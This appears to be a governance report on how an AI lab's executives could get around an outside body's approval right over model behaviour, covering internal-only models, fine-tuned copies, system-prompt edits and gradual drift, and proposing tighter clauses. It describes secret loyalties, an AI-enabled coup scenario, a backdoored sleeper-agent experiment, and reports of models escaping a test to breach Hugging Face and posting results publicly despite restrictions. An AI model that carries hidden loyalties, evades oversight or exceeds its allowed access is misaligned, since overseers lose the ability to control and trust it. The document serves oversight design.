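# How an AI lab's leadership could bypass outside approval of its models, and how to prevent it

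## What an outside keyholder approves, and four ways around it

Companies that build large AI models decide for themselves how those models should behave, including which requests they refuse, whose instructions come first, and what happens when an order conflicts with the law. An outside keyholder is a person or body the company doesn't control, whose approval it must get before it changes the behaviour it trains into its models. This approval right can be legally valid and still fail to constrain the company, because its effect depends on which events require the company to ask.

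### How a model comes to behave as it does

A large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In pre-training, engineers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled manner, so it will continue a sermon or a ransom note equally fluently.

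Post-training shapes how a model behaves. Developers describe how they want the model to act in a document that many of them call a model specification, then train the model on examples and scored attempts until its answers fit the document. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's specification forbids using its products to manipulate political views.

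A lab can resume training a model at any time. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A derivative is any model made from another by further training, by merging, or by distillation, which means teaching one model to imitate another's answers. Labs also have an ordinary reason to keep a helpful-only model, which follows any instruction without the usual refusals. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses to learn the worst that a model could do in the wrong hands, and this may require a separate variant. So a company can have good safety reasons to hold a model without the limits of its public models.

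A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Operators also choose the tools a model can use, the filters that block certain requests or answers, and the routing that sends a question to one model or another. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the governance research institute GovAI, divides current practice similarly. Data filtering and post-training change the model itself, while monitoring and access control are applied around it once it is in use. The weights, system prompt, tools, filters and routing together make up the configuration. Two services with identical weights can behave quite differently, so a keyholder who cares about behaviour has to approve configurations. The last configuration the keyholder approved is the approved baseline, and later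 changes are judged large or small against it.

A model is promoted when it moves from experiment to real work, for staff or for customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by scored trial and error. A lab that already stops at these points to check its own work could also require outside approval there.

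### Keyholder, adviser, auditor, regulator

A body is a keyholder only if the company is not allowed to go ahead when the body refuses or does not respond.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that reviews test results and safeguards, but its role is only advisory. Under the April 2025 framework, leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision on every deployment. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

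An auditor can inspect a company's models but cannot block their use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes independent evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and recommends that they publish detailed reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. A damning report may shame a company into stopping, but the company can already be using the model while the auditor writes the report. A keyholder will usually still need an auditor, because a keyholder who cannot inspect a change is approving only the company's description of it.

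Many regulators are only informed, and companies don't need their approval. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law amounts to adopting a voluntary plan of the company's own choice and being honest about it. Johnston was accusing OpenAI of failing to do even that, so he had reason to stress how little the law requires, but his description fits, since the law punishes departures from a plan the company wrote. Penalties can reach millions of dollars, but they come only after a violation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists both a "power to stop" and statutory access to models among the gaps in AI regulation. A regulator would be a keyholder if a company needed its licence before each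 change.

### The nearest existing case

The closest thing to a keyholder today is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which kept control when the company reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments before agreeing not to object to the reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter,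 sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may observe every company board meeting and receives the same information as company directors.

The committee has used this power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that follow the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that many other times the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that a release veto can work inside a leading lab. Much of the committee's influence seems to come from the fact that its review isn't finished until its questions are answered, which is useful for drafters of similar vetoes to know. The public does not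 know which models the committee delayed, or why. If Kolter chose the word "requested" carefully, the committee asked for those two delays rather than refusing to approve the releases, which is a weaker use of its power.

The committee's independence from the company is debatable. On paper, the nonprofit controls the company because it appoints the company's directors. But as of September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The California agreement called for at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year of the reorganisation, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff to oversee the company.

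OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing "major model releases", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the company's April 2025 framework, internal review depends on capability. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model is below the "High" threshold, its distilled or fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. OpenAI was already rewriting this framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

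These triggers are sensible for their original purpose but fit a keyholder's purpose badly. If a company retrained a model to defer to one executive rather than to its written specification, the new version could score the same as the old one on every weapons and hacking test. It would then be reviewed only if someone judged that the existing safeguards report no longer applied, and under the framework the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The committee's contractual right may well be broader than these triggers, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security".

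### Why leadership is the hard case

Most controls inside a company are designed for cases where a subordinate breaks the rules. A second engineer reviews each code change, a log records who opened the model weights, and a manager grants exceptions. But the person at the top of the company can replace the reviewer, ask for an exception, or set a deadline that shortens the review.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power, and counts the leaders of AI projects among the main risks, alongside heads of state and military officials. Today a chief executive who wanted a model to serve private ends would need engineers willing to build it, and some of them would refuse or tell others. That check would disappear once AI systems did the engineers' work and obeyed the chief executive. The executive could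 order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to the generation after, with no other human aware of it. Executives could also demand exclusive access to the strongest systems, giving ordinary-sounding reasons such as security or productivity.

One of Forethought's scenarios is especially useful for drafting an approval right because nobody in it does anything illicit. A lab trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would hurt productivity, and wins. The lab's new AI engineers will therefore carry out unethical but lawful orders, including a later order to tamper with their successor. The decision that mattered was what to train the model to do. Management made that decision in an open argument with its own staff, and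 an outside keyholder would have had a say in it.

Forethought recommends information security that is "robust against senior executives", so that even they cannot, on their own authority, access a model that has no guardrails. It concedes that such protections are hard to enforce because a determined leader could remove many of them, but adds that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they have a clear opportunity.

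All this is still hypothetical. Forethought documents no lab leader who has tried it, its argument rests on AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and Kolter reported no resistance at OpenAI. The gap in capability has narrowed since then. By September 2026 OpenAI had put its Astra model in the "Critical" class for cybersecurity, and cyber offence is one of the abilities Forethought singles out as useful for a coup. The case for binding leadership also applies to honest chief executives. One who is two weeks behind a competitor has the same permissions as a dishonest one, and the same reasons to think that a particular change need not go to the keyholder.

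### Four routes

Suppose an invented lab, Calder, has agreed with its keyholder not to release a new model, or retrain a released one, without the keyholder's approval, except for minor updates. The example below describes a year in which Calder gets around this clause, though its lawyers can say the company never broke it.

In February, Calder trains a model to put the chief executive's instructions above the specification's privacy rules, and gives it to staff. The model screens job applicants, sorts security alerts and writes much of the code for its successor. It is an internal-only model, which means the company uses it but does not offer it to anyone outside. The clause does not apply because Calder has not released the model.

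In May a government ministry wants an assistant that will help with surveillance work the approved model refuses. Calder copies the approved model and fine-tunes the copy, leaving the original on sale unchanged. The lawyers call the copy a customised edition of a model the keyholder has already approved, not a new or retrained model.

In August, someone spends an afternoon adding a paragraph to the system prompt of Calder's public chatbot, instructing it to favour the company's side whenever a user asks about a pending AI bill. No training takes place, so the weights still match the approved baseline exactly.

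Meanwhile, Calder has shipped eleven small updates this year under the heading "tone and reliability". In January the public model refused nine in ten requests from managers to read their employees' private messages, and by December it refused two in ten. No single update changed the refusal rate by as much as ten percentage points, and Calder compared each update with the previous one rather than with the approved baseline. Calder's clause requires fresh approval for a material change but doesn't define how large a change must be to count as material, which leaves Calder to decide.

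### Three conditions

An approval right would have to meet three conditions to survive Calder's year. The first is that it covers every change that matters. Calder's clause relies on the words "model", "release" and "retrain", and each of them leaves out something that alters behaviour. But a lab makes so many changes that work would halt if a keyholder had to approve every one, so the difficulty is writing a wider rule that still leaves out the changes that don't matter.

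The company also must not decide alone what falls under the rule. Its staff will have to sort changes first, because nobody else sees them in time. But if their decisions are final, the keyholder reviews only what the company chooses to send. This can easily happen without bad intent. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, leadership appoints the members of the group that decides whether a model is covered in doubtful cases.

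Finally, when the company breaks the rule, someone who can act has to find out. Part of this is technical. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. It changes if the file changes, so it can show whether the weights in use are the approved ones. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and model it is running, so it can show the same thing without relying on the company's word. Warnings must also reach people with the authority to act on them, because even a committee that can halt a release can do little about a danger nobody reports to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company's responders had tied suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, weeks before the July break-in, but advised that stopping it "was not required". No leader was evading a rule in that case,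 but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures.

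## Models kept for internal use

Calder's February model never went to a customer, so a clause about releases never applied to it. Real labs now hold such models, including their strongest. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, for the news site Axios, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some results from unreleased models are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

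According to Mills, people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, because the companies have struggled to make such models safe enough for the public. But a keyholder who can only veto releases would then hear nothing more about a company's most capable models, while the company went on using them. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

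AI labs usually use a model internally for some time before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the dates for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan to offer it generally. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch.

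A model used inside the company usually has more power and fewer limits than its public counterpart. It may be able to read the company's private code, change some of it, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff may use a helpful-only version. The usual defence of looser limits is that the company knows its employees and controls the environment, whereas anyone can sign up for a public chatbot. That is a fair reason to worry less about strangers, but it doesn't address what the company's own leadership might do with the model.

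An internal model also affects the models that come after it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a compromised or misaligned model doing AI research could skew safety results, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Calder's February model wrote much of its successor's code. If the keyholder's approval is first required when the successor is ready for release, an unapproved model will already have helped build it.

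A model kept for internal use can still have effects outside the lab. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited use by staff, that got past its restrictions during an internal test and posted its results on a public code-sharing site, although it had been told to post them only in the company's chat system.

### Three gaps in four sets of rules

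A private approval right would matter less if the law already required outside consent for internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill introduced in the US Senate. It finds the same three gaps, in varying degrees, in all four.

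One gap is that the rules don't make clear whether, or from what point, internal use of a model triggers any duty. Product law assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it. A model that helps design its successor is both part of the company's research and in use for its daily work, so the company can describe it as either.

The timing of assessments is another problem. The rules mostly call for an assessment at a fixed moment, but internal models keep changing because no customer depends on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting it to new tools and using it in more of its work. By March the system may be substantially more capable, but the company owes no new disclosure if each change counts as immaterial under its own criteria. A company can also develop one assessed model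 into several variants that change in different ways. Calder did something similar with its eleven small updates, though its customers could have noticed those.

The last gap is outsiders' lack of information. When a company sells a model, users, academic researchers, journalists and competitors produce evidence about it, whether or not the company cooperates. They can't do this for a model kept inside the company. Officials may have the power to demand documents, but they have to know there is something to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where the American regulator has inspectors on site, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols before testing begins.

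A keyholder can define what its approval covers more easily than a regulator can, because its agreement names the company and can name the kinds of use that need consent. It is no better placed than a regulator to find out which models the company has. The agreement can require the company to declare its models, but finding an undeclared one takes other methods.

### How each law treats internal use

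SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat internal use almost identically, and more explicitly than the other two. Both require a public report on a new frontier model only when the developer deploys it, which they define as making it available to a third party. Both also set separate duties for internal use. A large developer's published safety plan must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review whether its safeguards are adequate before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also send regulators confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

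Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use, the number of systems the model connects to, or how far the company relies on its output. Calder's model screened job applicants, sorted security alerts and wrote code, but a lawyer could still argue that three tasks are not extensive use. The summaries are due every three months or "pursuant to another reasonable schedule", a phrase quoted by Delaney and colleagues. Mythos Preview's 42 days of unannounced use would fit between two quarterly summaries. The regulator receives the company's summary without the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check it. Both laws also focus on catastrophic risk, so a truthful summary might not mention a model that quietly ranks the chief executive above the privacy rules.

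Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. Registration shows officials which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a lab keeps for internal use. The Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably covers a lab that runs its own system in the EU. Pistillo (2026) considers the question open and sets out the arguments on each side in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary.

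Pistillo examines three grounds for applying the EU AI Act to models kept for internal use: the Act's "own use" wording, its coverage of companies established in the EU, and its coverage of systems whose output people use there. Under the third, a lab with no European office might still come under the Act if someone in the EU relied on its internal model's output.

Two exclusions in the EU AI Act could exempt internal models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that happen before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab could say that its internal model only does research. Kwon and Casper argue that the first exclusion ends once the lab starts using the system, and that the second covers things like models built to study safety. A model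 that speeds up commercial product development also has a commercial purpose, so research is not its sole purpose. That seems the better reading of "sole", but courts don't have to accept it, and Pistillo singles out this exception as complex.

The Act treats a model and a system as different things. For general-purpose models, the key article mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service or own use. Under Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, a model should also count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Labs normally connect an internal model to tools and company data before staff can do much with it, so Kwon and Casper expect most working internal models to count as placed on the market in this way.

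Even if EU rules cover a model kept for internal use, officials would learn only a little about it. Kwon and Casper read the code of practice as requiring companies to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, the office mainly sees the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

AIREA, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give officials the deepest access of the four. The Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill defines developers broadly enough that a company training a very large system purely to automate its own research would arguably have to take part. But the bill's sanction for not complying is a ban on deployment, which it defines as releasing a system or giving access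 to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore run a powerful internal system for years in breach of its duty to participate, and the ban would not apply.

None of the four texts requires anyone's consent for internal use. Their main lesson for a keyholder is that copying the word "deploy" into an approval agreement is risky, because three of the four define it in a way that leaves out everything that happens inside the company. Any government test that a company must pass before release has the same limit, since a company that never releases a model never has to submit it.

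### When approval should fall due

Suppose Calder trains its next model from day 0 to day 120. On day 130 it lets staff use the model for ordinary work. On day 150 the model starts writing training code for its successor, the first use with consequences that are hard to undo. Calder releases the model on day 190. The agreement could require approval at any of these points, and each choice would leave a different part of the timeline uncovered.

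| Approval falls due at | Day | Days uncovered since training began | Days of staff use uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of training | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| First staff access | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| First consequential use | 150 | 150 | 20 |
| Release | 190 | 190 | 60 |
| Release, if Calder never releases the model | never | all | all |

The two columns of uncovered days measure different dangers. On each day of staff use, an unapproved model can affect the company and the people it deals with, while each day of training mostly adds to the pressure on the keyholder. By day 190 Calder has finished a product, promised it to customers and let it write its successor's code for 40 days, so a keyholder who objects then is asking the company to give all of that up.

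At the start of training, the model has no behaviour to examine, so the keyholder could approve only a plan, even though the table alone makes this look like the best time for approval. The plan would cover the specification, which people's instructions the model should put first, and which examples and scores will teach it to do so. Approving the plan is still useful, because an unacceptable plan is easiest to stop before anyone has carried it out. This cannot be the only approval, since a model can turn out differently from its plan, and the plan may change halfway through. Requiring full approval for every training run would also overwhelm the keyholder with experiments that the company will abandon.

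Post-training is a better time to review the plan, because it shapes most of how a model behaves. If Calder's post-training begins on day 90, the keyholder can stay out of pre-training, which is long and fairly neutral, and still review the plan before anyone teaches the model whom to obey. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants for reinforcement learning could supply some of the paperwork, although the company calls full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

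For the model itself, the choice is between requiring approval at the end of training and requiring it before first staff access. In the table, training ends ten days before staff get access, but staff can also get access while training is still under way. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company deployed several snapshots of the model for provisional internal use "throughout late-stage training", with more and more staff using them. If Calder did the same from day 100, a rule triggered by the end of training would leave 20 days of staff use uncovered, and a rule triggered by release would leave 90. Requiring approval before first staff access would leave none, because Calder would then need approval by day 100.

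OpenAI's own stages also support using staff access as the threshold. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the company's November document in detail. During research, OpenAI relies on closed environments and monitoring. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. A lab should know the date it grants that kind of access, so a rule based on that date is easier to enforce than one based on a judgement about when the lab went from researching the model to relying on it.

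An agreement should require outside approval of the training plan before post-training begins, and of the resulting configuration before staff can use it. Public release needs a further check, because the public version will usually have a different system prompt, filters and tools from the version staff have been using.

### Deciding what counts as use

If the keyholder must approve a model before staff first get access to it, the rule needs a definition of access that the company can't manipulate. A few engineers will always have to run a model to test it, and if that counted as access, the keyholder would have to approve the model before anyone could find out what it does.

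Kwon and Casper describe two ways to draw such a line. A functional test is based on what a system does, including whether the organisation relies on its work, whether it touches sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A mechanical threshold is a numerical limit, such as one on the total computing power a company has used to run the model. Functional tests measure what matters but depend on the company's own description of what it is doing. Mechanical thresholds are easier for outsiders to verify and harder to game, but they may cover the wrong models.

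A computing threshold has a severe weakness for a keyholder worried about misplaced loyalty. A rule might require approval once a model has processed ten billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. At a million tokens per agent per day, a project of that size would reach the threshold on the first day, though it might pose no risk to anyone. A private assistant that serves only the chief executive, also at a million tokens a day, would take about 27 years. A threshold low enough to cover the assistant would also cover nearly every experiment at the lab.

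A definition of internal models has to rely mainly on a list of what the models are used for, and Charnock and colleagues offer a good starting point. They define internally deployed models by "privileged tasks": AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure for building and running models. Their definition deliberately includes models that the company also sells. If a contract instead covered only an "internal-only model", a company could offer its model to a single outside customer and say that the term no longer applied. Delaney and colleagues similarly count staff use of a public model as internal use when the staff version has stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

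The list was made for the risks of AI development, though, and a keyholder needs to extend it. It omits screening job applicants, reading employees' messages and drafting lobbying campaigns, which are ordinary corporate tasks in which a model that serves one person's interests could do real damage.

A drafter can also make a functional test easier to check by listing permissions alongside purposes. People can argue about whether a model does "consequential" work. Whether it can write to the store that holds the training code is a matter of fact, and the company's access settings show the answer. A clause along these lines would have caught Calder:

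> The company will not let any model do work, for staff or for customers, until the keyholder has approved its configuration. Testing a model in a closed environment does not count as work, as long as nothing the model produces goes into another model's training, the company's code, or a decision about a person. A model counts as doing work as soon as it can write to the company's source code, training systems, weight storage or security tools, whatever the company calls the project.

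Under this clause, researchers could build a helpful-only model and test it in isolation without asking anyone, but could not give it to colleagues to use as an assistant. If Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for real work from the day they received it, the company would have needed approval by 24 February, not 7 April. The 10,000-agent project would stay exempt as long as its output was a proof and the agents stayed in their closed environment. The exemption would end if the company then trained its next model on the agents' successful reasoning. The clause is written this way because an unapproved model can pass on its tendencies through training data.

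Some cases would still be unclear. Staff who try out a snapshot on their real coding tasks are both testing the model and working with it. Under the clause, this counts as work as soon as the model can write to the company's code, which engineers would find strict. A computing threshold can still serve as a backstop, with the company required to notify the keyholder when a model it classes as under test is used more than a set amount.

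### The cost to research

One objection to requiring approval at this stage is that it would slow research. Kwon and Casper partly agree, arguing that rules that reach too far into research could discourage useful experiments. Delay also matters commercially, because a model that speeds up research is most valuable to the company in its first weeks, before competitors have one as good.

How much delay outside approval would cause depends on what the lab already does. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's review before staff get a model already covers its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Some tests replay records of past work from Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the new model would behave. The company also applies the same filters against cyberattack and bioweapon requests that it uses for the public. Most of the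 work a keyholder would want to see is therefore already scheduled, and outside approval adds the time the keyholder needs to read, ask questions and decide.

In Calder's timetable, staff get access to the model ten days after training ends. If the company hands over its results on day 120 and the keyholder takes ten days, the approval causes no delay. If the keyholder takes 24 days, staff access slips by two weeks, to day 144. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for the same length of time in the summer, so that it could strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. From 20 September to 1 October it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one of them had reached the internet.

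OpenAI's pauses suggest that a lab can accept a delay of this length, but OpenAI chose them itself after seeing something go wrong. A routine two-week wait for every model would be harder to accept, especially for a lab whose rivals had no keyholder. A keyholder can shorten the wait considerably by having full-time staff and by reading the training plan before post-training, so that the later review covers only what changed. But it can't approve models automatically when it misses a deadline, because the lab could then go ahead without its consent.

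One objection to strict outside approval before internal use is that it could delay the discovery of safety failures. In OpenAI's July account, a model passed the company's tests before staff received it, but limited, monitored use then exposed failures the tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. If an outside body had required complete assurance before anyone used the model, some of those failures might have appeared only later and among far more people.

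The need for evidence from real use is a good reason to grant approval in steps, but not to postpone it until release. A keyholder could allow fifty named staff to use a model for listed tasks, with full monitoring and an end date, and widen the permission after reviewing the records. The company would get its evidence while the keyholder controlled how much the model was used. Drug regulation works in roughly this way, with companies filing protocols before a trial and results during it. Under the November document, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The committee's oversight therefore extends beyond releases, but overseeing a decision is a weaker power than having to consent to it.

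### What the company should hand over

A keyholder asked to approve an internal model needs details about it, and the disclosure questions that Charnock and colleagues propose would serve well as a standard form. On capabilities, they ask how the model relates to the company's public ones and where it is notably stronger. On usage, they ask which tasks it does, how long it typically runs without a human steering it, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. On safety measures, they ask how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. On governance, they ask which uses the company prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, and how senior those employees are.

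The seniority of a model's users is unusually useful for this purpose. If only six executives can use a model, the keyholder should call the same day, because far fewer people could notice odd behaviour than if 3,000 engineers had access. The form should also ask which specification the company trained the model to follow and whose instructions the model puts first, since the proposed table covers neither.

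Delaney and colleagues propose that the company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. The report covers the danger of the model acting on its own and the danger of insiders misusing it. For each, the company sets out the means, motive and opportunity for harm. The insider half includes staff vetting, access by tier and records of security violations. It would ordinarily concern rogue employees, so a keyholder should ask the company to cover its executives too.

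Companies object that such documents would expose trade secrets or reveal their defences to attackers. To address this, both proposals would give the public a summary and let regulators or trusted outsiders see the details in confidence. Delaney and colleagues would put the insider material in a confidential annex. A keyholder bound by a confidentiality agreement could easily be included among those who see the details. Charnock and colleagues concede that no arrangement removes the risk that an outsider will find the company's practices alarming, but that possibility is the reason to require an outsider's approval.

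The report has to arrive with the request for approval, before any staff use the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Calder's staff would use their new model for only 60 days before release, so a purely quarterly report could miss that whole period.

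## Fine-tuned derivatives of an approved model

A rule that no model may do real work without approval seems to cover the ministry assistant that Calder built in May, unless, as Calder's lawyers claim, it is only a customised edition of a model the keyholder has already approved. To refute that claim, the keyholder would have to show at what point a copy with some extra training becomes a different model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's research centre, found no objective place to draw that line. It compares the problem to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. An approval agreement therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on where the line falls.

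### What a little training can change

An approved model that declines to help track a journalist still has most of the knowledge needed to do it, such as how to use phone records and face recognition, because it learned this in pre-training. Calder only has to change when its copy uses that knowledge, which can take far less training than acquiring it did. Because every answer comes from the same weights, an adjustment meant for one kind of request can also change the answers to others.

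*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. A reviewer who had approved the model before this training, and who tested the result without mentioning 2024, would have seen an ordinary coding assistant. Simple attempts to remove the behavior failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. According to the commentary, a surprisingly small number of tainted documents is enough to implant a trigger like this. The researchers built these models to study them, so the experiment shows that such training is possible, but not that any company has done it.

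Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning would shift a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. With most deep learning, nobody can predict the effect of new training data before seeing the data. A keyholder who approves "this model and any small amount of further training" therefore can't describe what they have approved.

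Labs nevertheless fine-tune all the time, mostly for reasons a keyholder would support. For example, when nurses complain that the model refuses to discuss drug doses, engineers train it to recognise the setting. A new tool needs answers in a particular format. Programmers want a version that knows the company's own code, and customers want a smaller one that costs less to run. Safety researchers, like those in the 2024 experiment, train bad behaviour into models to test whether anyone can detect or remove it.

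Forethought proposes that companies put models without guardrails behind interfaces that log every use, require several people to authorise access, or avoid building such models at all. But it acknowledges that technical staff often fine-tune models in their research, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against its specification. It says "more research is needed" on defending against this, though it suggests giving different teams control of different stages of development, so that no single team could carry a change all the way through. That would slow down a rogue engineer more than a chief executive, who can reorganise the teams.

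### Why computing power is a poor measure

An obvious way to sort serious changes from trivial ones is to measure how much computing each used. The European Union does this for some purposes, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that estimates the computing for many large language models:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

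Parameters are the model's weights. The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations each weight requires per token to make a prediction and then work out how to correct it.

Suppose Calder's model uses 600 billion weights for each token. (Many large models activate only some of their weights at a time, and only the active ones count here.) If the ministry fine-tunes it on ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each, or 10 million tokens, the estimate is 6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training run took 10²⁶ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than 900,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. Calder would have to fine-tune on about nine trillion tokens to reach that third.

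The same guidelines set out a way to estimate computing from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. By the Commission's figures for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, one chip running at half its peak speed would complete Calder's fine-tuning in about 20 hours. A thousand chips would take a little over a minute, while the original run would occupy 100,000 of them for 23 days. Real jobs would not match these estimates exactly, and reinforcement learning uses more computing because the model makes many attempts at each task. But even if that increased the computing a hundredfold, the fine-tuning would still be about 9,000 times below the threshold.

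The one-third threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines and applies when one company modifies a model that another company built. The modifier takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model as an indication of such a change. If the modifier doesn't know the original's training computing and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of a fixed number instead, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. A third of that is more than 90,000 times the computing in Calder's example.

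The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when a firm that modifies another developer's model should share that developer's legal obligations. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, so that firms can build on existing models without heavy paperwork, and that a firm above it need only document its own modification. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently meet the criterion. This is reasonable for a firm that adapts someone else's model to answer questions about dental insurance, but the threshold has little to do with whether a developer's own leadership has changed whom its model obeys.

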